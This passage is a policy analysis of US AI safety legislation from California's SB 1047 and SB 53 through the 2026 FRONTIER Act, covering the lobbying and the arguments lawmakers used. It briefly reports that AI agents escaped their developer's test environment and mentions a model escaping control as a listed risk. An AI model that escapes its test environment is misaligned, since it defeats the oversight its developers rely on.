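Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that this might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models could be equally dangerous. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised bills on "specific, known risks". The House Democrats' main argument had also been based on the distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical danger, and Newsom had drawn it in public two weeks earlier.

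Supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's reasons for vetoing it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz rejected the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough, and Alexander wrote that hardly anyone on either side wanted stricter rules for small models. Alexander instead blamed wealthy donors such as Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, though he had no direct evidence of what Conway told Newsom.

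The law Newsom signed a year later is better evidence. It also covered only the largest developers, so this limit can't have been the decisive objection.

### SB 53, the narrower bill

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards. KQED noted that they included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that outsiders check them, that the state protect whistleblowers and that companies report dangerous incidents.

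Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, the following month to reflect much of this advice. It required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. It didn't require companies to be able to shut down their models, and it created no new liability for harm the models caused. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation.

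The three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 supported SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the last votes. Technology trade groups opposed it, mostly arguing that each state would write different rules. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met European or federal standards. But the opposition was quieter than in 2024, and no one ran a campaign like the earlier one about jail. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, saying that it protected the public while letting the industry thrive.

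Three explanations for the different outcome are plausible:

- **Messaging.** Wiener now spoke mainly of transparency. But the bill was still about catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the dangers it listed included a model escaping its developer's control. A change of vocabulary alone is therefore a weak explanation.
- **The expert report.** It gave Newsom the scientific basis he had asked for, from a group that included a critic of SB 1047. Yet the report favoured outside checks on companies, and legislators dropped a requirement for audits before the final vote.
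- **Content.** The provisions that companies had fought hardest, above all liability and enforcement before harm, were gone.

The law's content probably mattered most. When the report's advice on audits conflicted with the industry's preference, the industry got its way. But the report could have been essential, because a governor who had just rejected a safety bill needed a reason to sign another one. Soon after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) had suggested much the same course in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They wanted companies to keep some freedom under a mandatory minimum of transparency, and they saw the perjury penalties as an unnecessary provocation. The Carnegie Endowment, which published their article, was led by one of the experts Newsom had chosen.

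### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The campaign then focused on Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to act. Technology companies and investors asked her to veto or rewrite the bill, saying it would eliminate jobs in the state and add to a patchwork of conflicting laws. The Verge reported that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on adverts against the bill on Meta's platforms. Leading the Future announced that its first electoral target would be Alex Bores, who co-wrote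 the bill. Supporters included AI researchers and more than 150 parents who asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. The parents' letter emphasised harm to children, although the bill addressed mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it. Hochul's office proposed replacing most of the bill's text with California's, and the final agreement in December was close to that. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's, and added a new state office to oversee developers. Hochul said that the law and California's would form a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind.

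Opponents failed to stop the law but got its strongest provision removed. California's SB 53 may have helped them by giving Hochul a ready-made text that a large state had already accepted. Copying it also addressed their warnings about a patchwork of state laws.

Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring audits, which had seemed too strict for California a year earlier. Its legislators passed SB 315 in May to make the largest models more transparent, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The governor signed it in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

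### The 99–1 vote against a federal moratorium

While California was drafting SB 53, Congress nearly made it unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the provision so that states wanting a share of new federal broadband money would have to accept the moratorium.

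Technology companies and investors lobbied for it, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Opponents had different reasons for resisting:

- Children's safety groups, including Common Sense Media, warned that the moratorium would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.
- Musicians and their trade bodies wanted to protect laws against voice cloning, such as the one Tennessee had passed in 2024.
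- Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected to losing the power to enforce their own laws. Seventeen Republican governors later did the same.
- AI safety groups lobbied and bought advertising in Washington, and Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Her allies objected that this condition would cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying the moratorium could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing it.

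The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the compromise collapsed, and others probably joined him because they could see it would lose. The coalition made a handful of Republicans unwilling to support the moratorium, which was enough to defeat it in a closely divided Senate.

It is hard to separate the effect of the safety groups' advertising from other influences. Advertising in Washington is cheap because only a few hundred people there need to see the message, but senators hardly mentioned the groups' main concern when explaining their votes. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who regretted voting for the House bill, came closest to raising it when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous.

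### The renewed push for pre-emption

The acceleration campaigns tried again within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Build American AI began advertising for a national standard the same month. Congress left the language out of the bill.

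President Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says the order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. It also said that the administration's proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety. The coalition that had defeated the moratorium thus won its best-known demand even from its opponents, but laws on catastrophic risk received no such protection.

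The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out that an executive order can't cancel a state law. In March 2026 the White House then released a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act were "impliedly preempted" if they conflicted with federal rules.

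Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May, after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law but before any court had ruled. Polis had doubted the original from the start, so the lawsuits were not his only reason to change it.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered Congress a compromise draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, called this an "AI amnesty". It gathered more than 40 child safety, labour, environmental and watchdog groups to ask Trahan to reject any deal that overrode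 state laws. It also published a poll in which 56% of Obernolte's surveyed constituents opposed what it called his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. If the poll question used that word, the result deserves the same suspicion as the Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047, because few people like to see a safety law weakened.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would stop states from adding obligations for developers in those areas but no others, so state laws on children, on companies that use AI and on governments' own purchases would survive. A policy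 director at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI, had criticised the first draft but praised the narrower limits on states.

The bill launched just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, which gave supporters a new argument. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such incidents should not stay secret. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, that lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate AI by September, but he warned that progress might be slow.

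The bill changed again after the midterms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. In June the head of the Tech Oversight Project had complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's outline moved towards her critics' position and used their term, "floor". The election had also just strengthened Democrats' bargaining position, so the change can't be attributed to the critics' campaign alone.

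By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, and the courts had not settled whether the administration's legal theories were valid. Even with Democratic majorities in the new Congress, Trump can veto a bill that protects stronger state laws. Any compromise will also have to specify who decides whether a state's law is stronger.

### Which arguments lawmakers repeated

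| Fight | Main case for safeguards | Main case against | What changed in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Preventing catastrophe | Start-ups, China, "science fiction" risks | Fewer powers to sue, no perjury penalty | Veto, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Conflicting state laws | Audits removed | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Preventing catastrophe, protecting children | Jobs, conflicting state laws | Release ban removed, fines cut | Law, December 2025 |
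| Moratorium | Children, artists, states' rights | China, conflicting state laws | Failed five-year compromise | Removal, July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Loss of stronger state laws | Narrower pre-emption | Pending, December 2026 |

Lawmakers rarely mentioned extinction, even when they supported laws written by people who fear it. Wiener talked about weapons and cyberattacks, Newsom about catastrophe and evidence, Hochul about a common standard, and Blackburn about children and artists. A Republican sponsor put an AI system's escape from control at the centre of her argument only in 2026, after a real incident. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups similarly took the risk seriously once they heard about the same escape.

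The broad coalition on present harms clearly did more than extinction warnings in the moratorium fight, but it had the easier task of blocking a measure rather than passing one. SB 1047 failed even though unions, actors and women's groups also backed it. A wide range of allies can make it risky for a politician to attack existing protections without making it attractive to sign a new law that the local industry hates.

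The two kinds of campaign also depended on each other. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing SB 53 or the RAISE Act. By helping to defeat it, a coalition that included parents, musicians and attorneys general kept state laws on catastrophic risk possible, although few of them had campaigned for such laws. People worried about catastrophe then supplied the bills. Neither the coalition's success nor the laws show that the public had accepted warnings of extinction.

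SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a fair test of what makes a bill succeed, since they had the same author, the same governor and many of the same campaigners. But the content, the message, the expert advice, the companies' positions and the party in the White House all changed between them, and two outcomes can't show which of these changes mattered. Legislators also anticipate opposition, so if Wiener left liability out of SB 53 because he expected another veto, the 2024 campaign against SB 1047 was still shaping California law a year later, even though the opponents of SB 53 lost. Officials' explanations are only a partial guide, since Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only large models and then signed SB 53, which also focused on them.

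The best-documented fights are those that drew national attention, which may make campaigns look more important than they usually are. State legislators now introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, and most die in committee without any advertising or open letters.
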